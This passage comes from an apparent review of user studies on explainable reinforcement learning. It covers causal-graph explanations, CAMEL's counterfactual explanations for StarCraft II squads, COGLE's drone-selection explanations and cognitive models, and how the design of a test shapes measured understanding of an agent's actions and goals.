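| Destroying the base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper also gives 50% for causal explanations in the first scenario, but its test statistics match 53%.)

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario. They were significantly better than causal explanations only when people built together with the agent (p < .001). To help the agent in that scenario, participants had to know which step would make the next one possible, and distal explanations provide this information. In the two scenarios where people predicted the agent's actions, the advantage over causal explanations could be due to chance (p = .297 and .095).

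The follow-up also tested the original explanations again, and the results were weaker than the first time. Causal explanations were significantly better than no explanations only in the first scenario (p = .019), in a test that treats each person's four answers as independent. A test on each person's total gives p = .056. The averages favored causal explanations in all three scenarios, but the benefit was small when people built together with the agent and uncertain in the other two.

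### Learning the graph from play

Both papers name the hand-drawn graph as a weakness, and the follow-up says that drawing one may be infeasible for larger problems. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from the agent's experience instead. Their software adds an edge from one variable to another if the first still helps to predict the second's next value once all the other variables are known. A neural network then learns the equations and estimates how much each edge matters for a given action. Unlike the original method, this one can handle continuous actions.

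Yu and colleagues tested their method on a small StarCraft II task in which the agent had 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible. The learned graph correctly showed that barracks require a supply depot and that the number of depots limits the number of marines. But it had no edge from workers to money, although any human player knows that more workers bring in more minerals. Yu and colleagues attribute the missing edge to the agent having rarely tried to build more workers.

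The graph was wrong about the game, but it may have described what the agent had learned better than a correct graph would have, especially as this agent was trained using the same model. A person drawing the graph by hand would have included the missing edge, and users would have had no hint that the agent might neglect its workers. Yu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the graphs and the agents' performance, but not whether people understood the agents better. Someone also still has to choose the variables, which the researchers reduced from hundreds to six.

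Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, raise another objection to action influence models. In a strategy game, each side controls many units at once, and most unit types can do only a few things. An edge showing that attacking units damage the enemy base is always present, and viewers learn nothing from it that they couldn't see by watching. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed actions from the edges. Their variables for MicroRTS, a simple strategy game for research, are mainly counts of each side's units and buildings.

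Their software considers each ordered pair of variables and predicts how the second will change. It makes one prediction with the first variable at its average and another with it one standard deviation higher, while keeping all the other variables, x, the same:

Effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

The model f adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and produces a range of estimates. The software draws an edge if the middle 95% of the estimates are all above or all below zero. On a version of MicroRTS with 14 variables, the method took half a second, compared with 7 to 21 seconds for two standard methods based on independence tests. A global graph summarizes the effects across many games, and a local graph shows their size in one situation.

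In one situation, the local graph shows that more barracks lead to more ranged units for the agent, which reduce the number of heavy units the opponent has. The agent then built a ranged unit, which destroyed one of the opponent's heavy units. The graph also shows the agent's ranged and heavy units reducing each other's numbers, which the researchers interpret as a trade-off in what the agent builds. The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than for the other links, because both edges disappeared from the researchers' example global graph when they required the middle 99% of the estimates to agree.

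The calculation also assumes that the variables include everything relevant, but unit counts leave out where the units are. If an agent tends to build ranged units when the enemy is far away, an effect of distance could look like an effect of the units. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates that should match the agent's behavior in the games they recorded, and do not claim to recover its internal reasoning.

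Eight experienced players of strategy games tried the system. Each answered one set of questions with a local graph and another without it. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier states and see a numerical importance score for each feature. All eight answers with the graph were correct, as were four of the eight without it. An exact test that treats the 16 answers as independent gives a p-value of about .08, and the researchers present the result as exploratory.

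The questions also suited the graph. One was which type of blue unit would be affected first if red built more heavy units, and the graph shows such effects with arrows. The players rated the local graphs highly for both understanding and trust, but one player could not understand the two-way link between ranged and heavy units until the experimenter explained it.

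## Causal explanations for a human and AI team in StarCraft II

Participants in the Melbourne studies mostly watched an agent and predicted its next move. Someone who works alongside an agent also has to decide when to rely on it. Charles River Analytics studied this decision in CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), its project for the DARPA program. Its partners were Brown University, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and Roth Cognitive Engineering. The company's project page, *CAMEL*, lists the four-year contract at close to $8 million.

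The page describes a hypothetical user who leads a small unit defending a fortified position. An unmanned ground vehicle could help with supplies and reconnaissance. Its AI performs well on average but sometimes makes inexplicable errors with catastrophic results. The leader has to know what conditions make it fail in order to decide when to send the vehicle out.

### Experimenting on the agent

The Melbourne team's graph describes how StarCraft II works, whereas CAMEL's causal model describes the agent. The model's variables describe the situation in terms a user understands, and its outcome is the agent's action. The basic method is to vary the situation, record what the agent does, and infer which changes would have led it to act differently.

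The team first applied causal models to image classifiers. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) used autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data, to turn the activity inside a classifier into concepts that people could recognize. They then modeled how these concepts affect the classifier's output and picked out the most influential ones.

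In *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (2019), Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues tested causal explanations of a pedestrian detector on 22 people. The explanations increased trust and acceptance but did not help people predict the system's output. The team's study of the Amidar agent, which used a different kind of explanation, was inconclusive on prediction.

For StarCraft II, the team built its model from derived variables, which software can calculate from the raw data that the agent receives. One example is the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes the procedure, which has four main steps:

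1. Record the derived variables and the agent's actions over several hundred episodes.
2. Fit a probability model that links the variables to the actions.
3. To explain an action, start from the current values and look for changes that would lead the model to predict a different action.
4. Put the result into a sentence.

Suppose the agent sends its squad to location B2 when there are two enemies in the top half of the screen. The software tries other enemy counts and finds that the model predicts a move to A3 if there are three or more. The player then reads that the AI would have moved to A3 if the number of enemies in the top half had been greater than two.

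According to XAITK, the model was more than 99% accurate on data held out of training, so the agent's choices must have followed the derived variables closely. An agent that reacted to fine details of the screen would be much harder to describe with such variables.

However, high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the counterfactuals are correct. In a hypothetical example, large waves of enemies usually enter from the top, and the agent reacts only to the size of the wave. A model could predict the agent's actions almost perfectly from the number of enemies in the top half, because the two variables nearly always change together, but the player would get a false explanation. To find out which variable matters, the researchers would have to move some enemies to the bottom half without changing the total number, and see what the agent did. Ordinary play might never include such a case, so it matters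 whether the researchers deliberately varied the situation or only recorded it.

### Which counterfactual to show

Even with a correct causal model, it is difficult to choose which cause to give as the explanation, because many different changes could have altered the agent's action. Druce and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gardener who fails to water some flowers, which then die. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but nobody would explain their death by saying that the Queen didn't.

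Both counterfactuals are true, and both require the same change, which is that someone waters the flowers. People choose the gardener because watering flowers is a gardener's job. A causal graph of water and flowers doesn't contain this information, so software that relies on the graph alone has no basis for choosing between the two explanations.

The same difficulty arises in a battle. In an example on the company's page, a user asks why the agent attacked, and the answer is that it would have retreated if the health of "enemy-294" had been 50% higher. Perhaps it would also have retreated if its own squad had been smaller, if two more enemies had arrived, or if the base had been farther away. Miller's work on contrastive explanation helps a little. If the user wants to know why the agent attacked rather than retreated, the software can ignore changes that would have led the agent to do something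 else. But this doesn't rule out any of these four changes, since they all lead to a retreat.

A designer could choose the smallest change, but the result would depend on how they compare different kinds of variables. There is no natural way to decide whether two extra enemies are a larger change than 50% more health. The designer could also exclude changes that cannot occur in the game, or prefer variables that the player can see and use later. By that last standard, the sentence about the top half of the screen is better than the one about enemy-294, because the player can apply it to the next wave, when enemy-294 may be dead.

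Both sentences describe what would have changed the agent's action, but the player also needs to know whether either action was any good. A player could learn exactly when the agent retreats and still not know when retreating loses the battle. The interface does display the AI's confidence, along with its actions and the variables it considered. The confidence display helps only if the agent is less confident when it is about to fail, but the Amidar agent overestimated its prospects most in the situations it handled worst.

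### A game that people could learn

The team's first attempt at a StarCraft II study was too complex to explain to people in an hour. Participants had to understand the game before they could make sense of an explanation of the agent. Druce and colleagues came to believe that explanations need to be closely tailored to the situation where people use them.

The final version is much simpler. The player commands marines and defends a central base against waves of alien creatures called roaches. The player can control a squad directly or hand it to an AI. The explanations come in an after-action review at the end of an episode, so the player doesn't have to read them during a fight.

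Handing over a squad is a useful test of understanding because the decision affects the game. A participant who expects the agent to fail can take control and prevent the loss, whereas in a prediction task they would only give an answer. DARPA also had a similar decision in mind for its operators.

### Agents that failed on purpose

In the capstone study, the team's final evaluation, the researchers deliberately made the agents fail in about a third of the waves. The failures occurred under set conditions, so players had a definite rule to learn. The researchers measured performance as participants played first alone, then with the AI but no explanations, and finally with the AI after receiving explanations.

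To illustrate the value of such a rule, suppose a squad controlled by the AI earns 10 points in a wave the AI handles well and 1 point in a wave where it fails. The same squad controlled by the player would earn 6 points in either wave.

| How the player uses the AI | Average points per wave |
|---|---|
| Never hands over the squad | 6.0 |
| Always hands over the squad | 7.0 |
| Hands it over only when the AI will do well | 8.7 |

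In this example, knowing that the AI fails a third of the time is enough to justify always using it, but most of the possible gain comes from knowing which waves it will lose.

Druce and colleagues report that people's mental models and the team's score improved only after the explanations, not with access to the AI alone. According to the company's page, participants found the explanations usable, useful and understandable, and they followed the agent's recommendations in situations where it performed well but not where it performed poorly.

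That last result matters most to an operator, and the team could not have found it from the average trust ratings in its earlier studies. In the capstone study, people's reliance on the AI apparently varied with its performance. An explanation that only made people like the AI more would have led them to use it more in every wave, including the ones it was going to lose.

The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because Druce and colleagues do not give the number of participants and write that they present the full findings elsewhere. The company's page gives no figures, and neither does Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, a news item about the project which repeats that players formed more accurate mental models and achieved higher scores. *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022) presents a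 playable version of the system with example explanations. None of these descriptions shows how large the gains were or how easily they could have arisen by chance.

### Practice as a rival explanation

All participants received the explanations last. By then they had played more waves, spent more time with the AI, and seen it fail more often. Any of these could have raised their scores even if the explanations didn't help.

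The timing of the gains counts against the simplest version of this objection. If people had just been getting better at the game, their scores should also have risen between the first stage and the second. But in the second stage they also had to learn to work with an AI while playing, which could have canceled out the benefit of practice until the third.

Experience with the AI, which began only at the second stage, is a more serious rival explanation than experience with the game. A player who sees the AI lose several waves may notice what those waves have in common. Participants didn't improve before the explanations, which suggests that they hadn't worked out the rule by then, but some might have done so with a few more waves.

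Reviewing an episode could also have helped players, even if the explanations added nothing, because it gave them time to think about what happened. In Oregon State's experiment on after-action review, both groups had the same search trees, but the group that followed a structured procedure found far more flaws.

A second group that played the same number of waves and reviewed them without explanations would have separated these effects. They could have watched replays, much as Zhang and colleagues let players without a causal graph look back at earlier states of the game.

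Later research on human and AI teams offers another study design. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), 50 people in separate groups worked with an AI repeatedly. Some could inspect the AI's policy as a decision tree or modify it. Everyone gains practice, so a difference between groups is easier to attribute to what they could see or change.

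In the company's news item, Jeff Druce, who led CAMEL, describes the explanations as part of training with a complex AI rather than a "one-off" exposure to it. Druce would therefore probably not want to separate explanations from practice entirely. Moody and colleagues also make training the user's mental model part of the system. This is a sensible way to use explanations, and it may be why the capstone study succeeded when the pedestrian and Amidar studies had not improved prediction. But the capstone study also used a different task and an agent with a planted rule, and either could explain the better result.

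### Explanations that people understood and rejected

The explanations did not correct everyone's mental model. Druce and colleagues write that people come up with "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI works and that these ideas are often hard to change. Some participants understood a correct explanation of when the agent failed but rejected it because no human would fail that way.

These participants would do well on a test of whether they understood the explanation, and they might rate it as clear, but they would still hand over the squad at the wrong time. In Hoffman and colleagues' account, a good explanation leads to a good mental model. That account needs a further condition here, which is that the user believes the explanation.

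Their mistake is understandable. People predict each other's behavior by assuming that others have roughly sensible reasons, and in familiar situations this also works fairly well for a competent agent. The assumption fails for agents such as the one in Amidar, which can be defeated by a single filled-in line segment that would not defeat a human who had mastered the game. Users may therefore find a correct explanation of an agent's failure hardest to believe when they most need it.

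Seeing the agent fail might help a player who already understands the explanation more than better wording would. The interface could ask the player to set up the condition, predict the result (as in the Oregon State review) and then watch the agent fail, perhaps several times.

How researchers introduce a failure may matter too. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants compared a normal agent with a deliberately flawed one. The researchers told them that one agent had malfunctioning sensors and asked them to identify it before and after seeing 20 explanations. A broken sensor gives people a reason to expect behavior that no healthy human player would show. CAMEL's participants might have found the agent's failures more believable if they had known of a similar cause.

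### Planted and natural failures

Planting the failures let the researchers check people's mental models against a correct answer, and it gave the explanations something definite to convey. The team also concluded from the program that many RL agents that seem to perform well are extremely brittle and poorly suited to explanation. The Amidar agent's failures followed no simple rule that the team could have told a user.

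Some natural failures resemble planted ones. The agent in Oregon State's four-quadrant game went on suicide missions when its health ran low, and the Tug of War agent wrongly predicted that damaged bases would recover. A user could learn either failure as a short rule. The capstone study is reasonable evidence about such failures, subject to the doubts about practice and sample size.

Failures without a clear boundary would be harder to explain. In the invented scoring example, a player who knows the exact rule averages 8.7 points per wave. Suppose the best available rule identifies only 70% of the waves that the AI will lose and 70% of those it will handle well. A player who follows this rule averages about 7.4 points, barely more than the 7.0 from always handing over the squad. If the rule were less than about 62% accurate, the player would do better to ignore it.

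Natural failures may also be much rarer. A player sees many failures in a short session with an agent that fails in a third of its waves, and even the people who rejected CAMEL's explanations had the chance to watch the agent fail. The better driving policy in the Berkeley study of critical states crashed only about once every 700 time steps. A participant could review many episodes of such an agent without seeing a failure, and would have to accept the explanation without any experience to support it.

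Researchers have continued to develop reviews for human and AI teams. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) introduces a browser version of Minecraft in which people and agents carry out short missions together and then review them with an explanation tool. Charles River Analytics went on to a $3 million project for the US Navy called EXTRA, which again uses small StarCraft II games. The company plans to train more robust agents as well as explain their decisions, which would address the brittleness directly.

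## Choosing between simulated delivery drones

Players in the CAMEL study had to decide when to rely on a single AI, and Charles River Analytics reported that explanations helped them do so. In COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), another project in the DARPA program, people judged which of two AI-controlled drones would be better for each mission. PARC led the project. The *Gallery of Past Projects* on Mark Stefik's website lists its partners as Carnegie Mellon, West Point, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and the universities of Edinburgh and Michigan.

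PARC originally wanted COGLE to help people "understand and predict the behavior of an autonomous system" (Printed Electronics Now, 2017). The project made less progress than PARC had hoped. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021) report in *Explaining autonomous drones* that explanations did little to teach people to pick the better drone on their own.

### The missions and the pilots

The drones deliver supplies to field units in simulated mountains. The risks depend on the terrain, the drone's flight decisions and the mission's goals. Both drones are imperfect, and which one is better varies from mission to mission, so a user has to judge each mission separately.

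*Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team trained a pilot for an earlier version of the task, in which the drone brought food, water, first aid or communications equipment to lost hikers. The team trained the pilot in a simplified three-dimensional grid using A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy directly. The pilot could then fly in MAVSim, the project's more detailed simulator.

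The pilot received two images at each step. One was a map of 20 by 20 squares, and the other was a vertical slice of the space just ahead, showing obstacles at each altitude. The pilot could turn left or right, go straight ahead or take either diagonal, while climbing, descending or staying level, which made 15 moves. A sixteenth action dropped the package. The simulated aircraft had fixed wings, so it had to keep moving forward and could not turn or climb sharply. Whether a package survived depended on the terrain below, and the altitude of the drop affected how it fell.

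The pilot learned only to fly to a hiker who was already visible on the map and to drop the package nearby. Ordinary programs loaded the supplies, searched for the hiker and flew the drone home. The pilot performed reasonably well, but it sometimes took a bizarre route or circled the hiker many times before dropping the package. A person watching could not easily tell whether the circling was harmless or a sign that the pilot would fail on a harder mission.

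### What, why and where

COGLE's explanations of the delivery missions answer three questions. In an invented example, a unit is waiting in a narrow valley behind a ridge. Drone A flies around the ridge and drops its package from low altitude over grass. Drone B flies straight over the ridge and drops its package from high up, near some trees.

| Question | What the explanation provides | Example |
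|---|---|---|
| What? | A written comparison of the two plans | Drone A drops the package from a lower altitude than drone B. |
| Why? | The competencies that account for the difference | Drone A can descend into a narrow valley, and drone B cannot. |
| Where? | A map that highlights risks along the route | The map marks the trees beside drone B's drop point. |

The researchers used counterfactual experiments to identify competencies, which are things a pilot is able to do. In the invented mission, they might widen the valley and run drone B again. If it then descended and dropped the package from low altitude, the narrow valley had probably stopped it before. If it still stayed high, they would have to look for another reason, such as a general failure to descend before a drop. The answer is therefore based on tests of the pilot itself, whereas the hand-drawn graph in the Melbourne studies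 mainly described the game.

The "why" explanation is also the only one of the three that teaches users something about a drone that applies beyond the current mission. A user who learns that drone B cannot descend into narrow valleys can use that fact in later missions that involve a narrow valley. The map and the comparison of plans mostly help with the current mission, although people may learn from the map to look for obstacles they would otherwise miss.

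Even with a correct list of each drone's competencies, the user still has to work out which drone to choose next. If drone A handles valleys well but often clips trees, and the next unit is in a wooded valley, the user has to judge how narrow the valley is, how dense the trees are, and whether a drop from high up would be good enough.

### A cognitive model between the pilot and the user

Software cannot read a concept like "narrow valley" directly from a pilot's neural network and put it into a sentence. Gunning and Aha describe a three-layer design meant to address this. A learning layer contains the neural networks, an explanation layer contains what the user sees, and a cognitive layer between them connects what the networks have learned to terms people use.

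Carnegie Mellon's researchers built the cognitive layer with ACT-R, a computational theory of how the human mind stores and retrieves information. They record many of the pilot's decisions, describing each situation in human terms, and store the records as the model's memories. To predict what the pilot will do in a new situation, the model takes a weighted average of the actions it remembers:

V = Σ Pᵢvᵢ

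Here vᵢ is the action in record i, and Pᵢ is the probability of recalling that record, which is higher when the recorded situation resembles the current one. In an invented example, the model predicts whether the pilot will climb (1) or stay level (0) with a tree ahead and no hiker nearby. Each difference between a record and the current situation divides the record's weight by about 2.7.

| Tree ahead | Hiker nearby | Recorded action | Probability of recall |
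|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Climb (1) | 0.58 |
| No | No | Stay level (0) | 0.21 |
| Yes | Yes | Climb (1) | 0.21 |

The estimate is 0.79, so the pilot will probably climb. Without the tree it would be 0.33, and with a hiker nearby, 0.91. The tree therefore influences the prediction more than the hiker does. Somers and colleagues call this influence cognitive salience and measure it by calculating how fast the estimate changes as each feature changes slightly. A saliency map does something similar for pixels, but here the features are things a person can name.

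Their clearest demonstration uses a program that loads supplies onto the drone. The researchers gave it three faults: it always loads food, always loads communications equipment and never loads water. They recorded its behavior for all 16 combinations of needs and then asked the cognitive model about a hiker who needed food and first aid but no water.

| Supplies | Estimate (1 = loaded) | What influences the estimate |
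|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | Almost nothing |
| Water | 0 | Nothing |
| First aid | 0.68 | Mainly whether the hiker needs first aid |
| Communications equipment | 1 | Almost nothing |

The estimate for water looks correct, since this hiker doesn't need any. But the salience shows that the hiker's needs don't affect whether the program loads water, so a user can infer that it will also load none for a thirsty hiker. Operators need this kind of warning before a failure occurs. However, the example is much easier than a real mission because the model's training covered every possible case and the faults were simple.

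The researchers displayed salience for the pilot's flight decisions as bars above the five columns of the forward view. In one example, four columns contained trees at the drone's altitude and had high bars, while the only safe column had a low one. The researchers hadn't expected this and concluded that the pilot was avoiding danger rather than seeking safe areas. A user might easily misread the display and expect the drone to fly toward the tallest bars.

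The prediction also has a weakness, because the average of two good moves can be a bad one. The model gave each of the 15 moves a number and averaged the numbers. It got 6.8, which the researchers rounded to 7, meaning forward and to the left, and this was the safe route. But if move 1 were a left turn, move 8 straight ahead and move 15 a right turn, a pilot that dodged left half the time and right half the time would average 8, and the model would predict that it flies into the tree.

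Somers and colleagues did not test either prototype display with users. Both displays explain the cognitive model's imitation of the pilot, so they are only as reliable as that imitation.

The team also proposed modeling the user. In *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture*, Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2021) argue that software with cognitive models of both the person and the agent can find where their decisions diverge and explain those points. For example, if a user's past choices suggest that they ignore altitude when judging a drop, the software could explain altitude and leave out what the user already understands. According to XAITK's *Cognitive Models for Common Ground Modeling*, the method can also infer whether a person needs an explanation, and it adapts as the person learns the task. Such software could offer help to people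 who don't realize they need it.

### Explanations after the decision

In COGLE's user study, participants judged which of the two drones was better for a mission and then received explanations. As in Oregon State's study of reward bars, an explanation could therefore help only with later decisions. Stefik and colleagues call this a model induction study because participants had to build their own model of the drones from one mission to the next.

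The explanations had a small effect on people's ability to identify the better drone, though the article's abstract does not quantify it. Participants did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

Stefik and colleagues attribute this largely to the task being combinatorial, meaning that the result depends on how separate choices combine. With 15 possible moves at each step, the pilot in the earlier grid had about 577 billion possible sequences of ten moves, although many would have ended in a crash. A low drop may protect the package but require a descent between trees, which the drone can make only if it arrives from certain directions. An explanation that mentions the descent on one mission may not teach people how to assess the next mission.

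The diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. Participants only had to compare two finished plans, which is far easier than searching through billions of possible plans. People can also learn to judge some complicated plans by experience, as good chess players do, so longer training might have produced a larger effect. The result also does not show which of the three kinds of explanation failed to help. People may have understood the competencies but not recognized which ones the next mission required, or they may have forgotten the competencies by then.

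Cognitive models could help distinguish these possibilities. *CoAX* (2026) uses one to study how people interpret and misuse explanations of AI. Like COGLE's model, it represents people as deciding by recalling and adapting past cases, and it adds limits on memory and attention. Such a model could estimate how many missions a person would have to see before the explanations made a difference, though researchers would still need to check the estimate against real participants.

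### Explanations before the decision

Looking back on the project, Stefik and colleagues suggest that people would benefit more from explanations they receive before choosing a drone. Users would then see the comparison, the competencies and the marked risks while deciding whether to trust the system's choice, and would not have to remember anything from earlier missions or do the pilots' reasoning themselves.

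This seems to suit COGLE's explanations better, since a map that shows an overlooked cliff is more useful before the drone takes off. It also suits DARPA's intended operator, who could normally consult the system before delegating a mission to it.

Success in this task means choosing the better drone. A person may do that with the explanation in front of them and still be unable to predict what either drone will do without it. They may also be following the system's recommendation without using the explanation at all. If the system recommends the better drone on 80% of missions, a user who always accepts will be right 80% of the time, however poor the explanation is.

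To do better than accepting every recommendation, the user has to reject bad ones without rejecting too many good ones. If the explanation leads them to reject half of the bad recommendations and 5% of the good ones, they will be right on 86% of missions (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.5). If they reject 15% of the good ones instead, they will be right on 78%, which is worse than the 80% they would get by accepting everything. A fair test would therefore compare people who see a recommendation and an explanation with people who see only the recommendation, and would include missions on which the system is wrong.

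The team does not appear to have run such a test. The project's page on Mark Stefik's website lists no publication later than the team's article. In *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022) write that COGLE's pre-decision explanations were "especially beneficial", but Stefik and colleagues offer the idea as a reflection on their results, not a finding.

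Other researchers have continued to study information that an operator could use before a mission. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, 2025), an aircraft estimated its own ability to achieve the outcomes that matter on a mission, and the estimates reflected changes in that ability. Conlon argues that such estimates could help people decide when to rely on the aircraft. They answer the operator's question more directly than an account of the flight plan does, but they give the operator less to check if the estimates are wrong.

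### Combining two imperfect pilots

Even a user who chooses well can do no better than the best drone available, and in real use every drone might lack some skill that the mission requires. The COGLE team therefore built a proof of concept that automatically combined knowledge from several imperfect AIs and found better solutions than any of them had alone.

In an invented example, drone A reaches the unit safely 90% of the time but drops the package successfully on only 50% of the flights that arrive. Drone B arrives 60% of the time and then succeeds with 90% of its drops. Drone A therefore completes 45% of its missions and drone B 54%, so a user who has to choose one should send B. A plan that combined A's route with B's drop could succeed 81% of the time.

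That figure assumes the two parts fit together. Drone A might arrive too high or facing the wrong way for B's approach, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and turn around. B's training may also not have included drops from the position where A leaves it, and learned policies often fail in unfamiliar states. Someone would have to test the two parts together.

If combining plans worked reliably, the user would no longer need to work out which drone suits which mission. They would instead have to judge a plan that neither pilot would have produced, so what they had learned about each drone from earlier missions might help less.

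## Predicting actions, performance or goals: what the tests measure

In the drone study, people judged which of two pilots would do better on each mission. Other researchers have instead tested whether people can predict an agent's next action or identify its goal. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks can be useless for another, so a claim that people "understood" an agent means little unless we know which task they did.

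### Five questions about one robot

Suppose a warehouse robot carries boxes to a loading bay. Its training rewarded each delivery, and it learned to follow a yellow line on the floor. It delivers 95% of its boxes when the floor is dry, but only 40% when it is wet and glare hides the line. The robot also estimates that every trip will take ten minutes, though some take twenty.

| What a study tests | Question about the robot | Earlier case |
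|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it turn left at the next junction? | The four-quadrant game |
| Performance | How many of its next 20 boxes will it deliver? | The Amidar interface |
| Reliance | Should a person carry this box instead? | The CAMEL squads |
| Faulty reasoning | Which of its estimates are wrong? | The Tug of War search trees |
| Goal | Is it trying to deliver boxes or to save its battery? | Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards |

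A worker who has noticed that the robot follows the yellow line can predict its turns on a dry floor without knowing that it fails on a wet one. A manager who has read the delivery records knows to send a person on wet days, but can't say which way the robot will turn. Someone who knows the robot's goal might wrongly expect it to take a shortcut where the line makes a detour. An engineer who discovers the error in the robot's time estimates has found a real fault, but can't use it to predict the route, because the robot follows the line whatever the estimate.

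Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compare the practical merits of such tests. A prediction of the agent's next action is easy to check, but people may guess it, and one action out of thousands reveals little about what the agent is doing overall. To test whether people can name an agent's goal, researchers have to train several agents with different rewards. They could instead ask about sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, but there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal. A team's score is easy to record, but a team can do well without any explanation.

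The test also limits which explanations researchers can study. If an explanation names the agent's next action, asking people to predict that action is pointless.

### Choices that decide a score

Two studies of the same question can get different results because their tests were set up differently. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies and attributed them mainly to differences in method.

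One such difference is how often a guess would be right. Iyer's participants matched saliency frames to clips correctly 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Lage's participants predicted treatments correctly 45% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Dividing the gain over guessing by the largest possible gain gives 22% for Iyer's participants and 27% for Lage's, so Lage's participants did slightly better by this measure despite their lower accuracy.

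Someone who knows nothing about the agent can also score higher than the number of options suggests. If the warehouse robot goes straight ahead at 80% of junctions, a person who always answers "straight ahead" will be right 80% of the time. People can also do well by working out what a sensible agent would do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, dealt with a similar problem in tests on classifiers by balancing cases the classifier got right against cases it got wrong. Researchers who study agents could balance sensible moves against odd ones.

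Giving credit for "I don't know" rewards caution. Madumal and colleagues gave two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know", so guessing raises a person's expected score only if they are more than 50% likely to be right. If two people each have a 40% chance of being right on each of the eight questions, the one who always answers will average 6.4 points, and the one who always says "I don't know" will get 8. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time, so that people could not make an explanation that covers only a few cases look good by skipping the rest. But a forced answer doesn't show whether people know the limits of their knowledge, unless they also rate their confidence.

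What a prediction test measures also depends on whether people can see the explanation while they answer. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people inferred the action of a Ms. Pac-Man agent while looking at its decision tree, which tests whether they can read the tree. Anderson and colleagues showed each explanation only after the prediction, so people had to apply what they had learned to a new map. In practice, an operator planning a mission may have time to consult an explanation, while one who has to react quickly must rely on memory.

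If the test repeats familiar situations, people can pass by remembering what the agent did. New situations are a better test, but researchers still have to choose them. If an agent fails in 2% of situations, a random set of ten has an 82% chance of containing no failures, so researchers would learn almost nothing about whether people can anticipate failures. Researchers can include failures on purpose, as Khanna's team did with its flawed search trees, but the scores then don't show how well people would do in ordinary use.

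When people always receive the explanation last, as in the CAMEL study, they have also had the most practice by then. Hase and Bansal tested 32 students before and after they saw explanations, so practice may have contributed to any improvement. Even so, only two of their 20 comparisons showed a significant gain, and chance alone would produce about one. Randomizing the order spreads the effect of practice evenly, but people cannot unlearn what an earlier explanation taught them about the agent. Separate groups avoid this problem but require more participants.

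### Naming the agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward. The first earned points for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make vulnerable, and the third for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life as quickly as possible.

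The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person answered four questions with each of four explanations, in random order, and then rated the explanation from 1 to 5. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
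| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they identified far fewer goals with the sentence. They were second most accurate with the forecast of rewards but gave it the lowest ratings. Within each type of explanation, people who gave higher ratings for ease or understanding were no more accurate than those who gave lower ones.

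People's confidence predicted their accuracy for only some explanations. Those who watched the video were right 60% of the time when very confident and 31% when unconfident. Those given the sentence were right only 21% of the time when very confident, which is worse than guessing.

Accuracy also varied widely between goals, which the averages don't show. With the reward forecast, people correctly identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but did little better than chance on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. With the sentence, people did best on the agent whose goal was to survive (46.5%). But they chose "survive" for 144 of their 400 answers, so some of that accuracy came from a general preference for that answer.

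This test suits explanations that cover more than the next move. If the researchers had asked people to predict the next action, the sentence would have given them the answer and ranked first rather than third. Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such a sentence as the baseline instead of no explanation. Compared with that baseline, the video clearly helped and the saliency map did not.

However, no participants simply watched the agent play from the situation in question. The explanation that did best was a clip of the agent's behavior, so people might have done just as well with ordinary footage. Towers and colleagues also note that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that the study had no attention checks partway through.

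### Trees, text and programs

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) compared four ways of presenting the same policy, a three-level decision tree that controlled a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each of the 231 participants saw the policy as a tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short program of if-else statements. All four contained the complete policy, so any difference between them came from the format.

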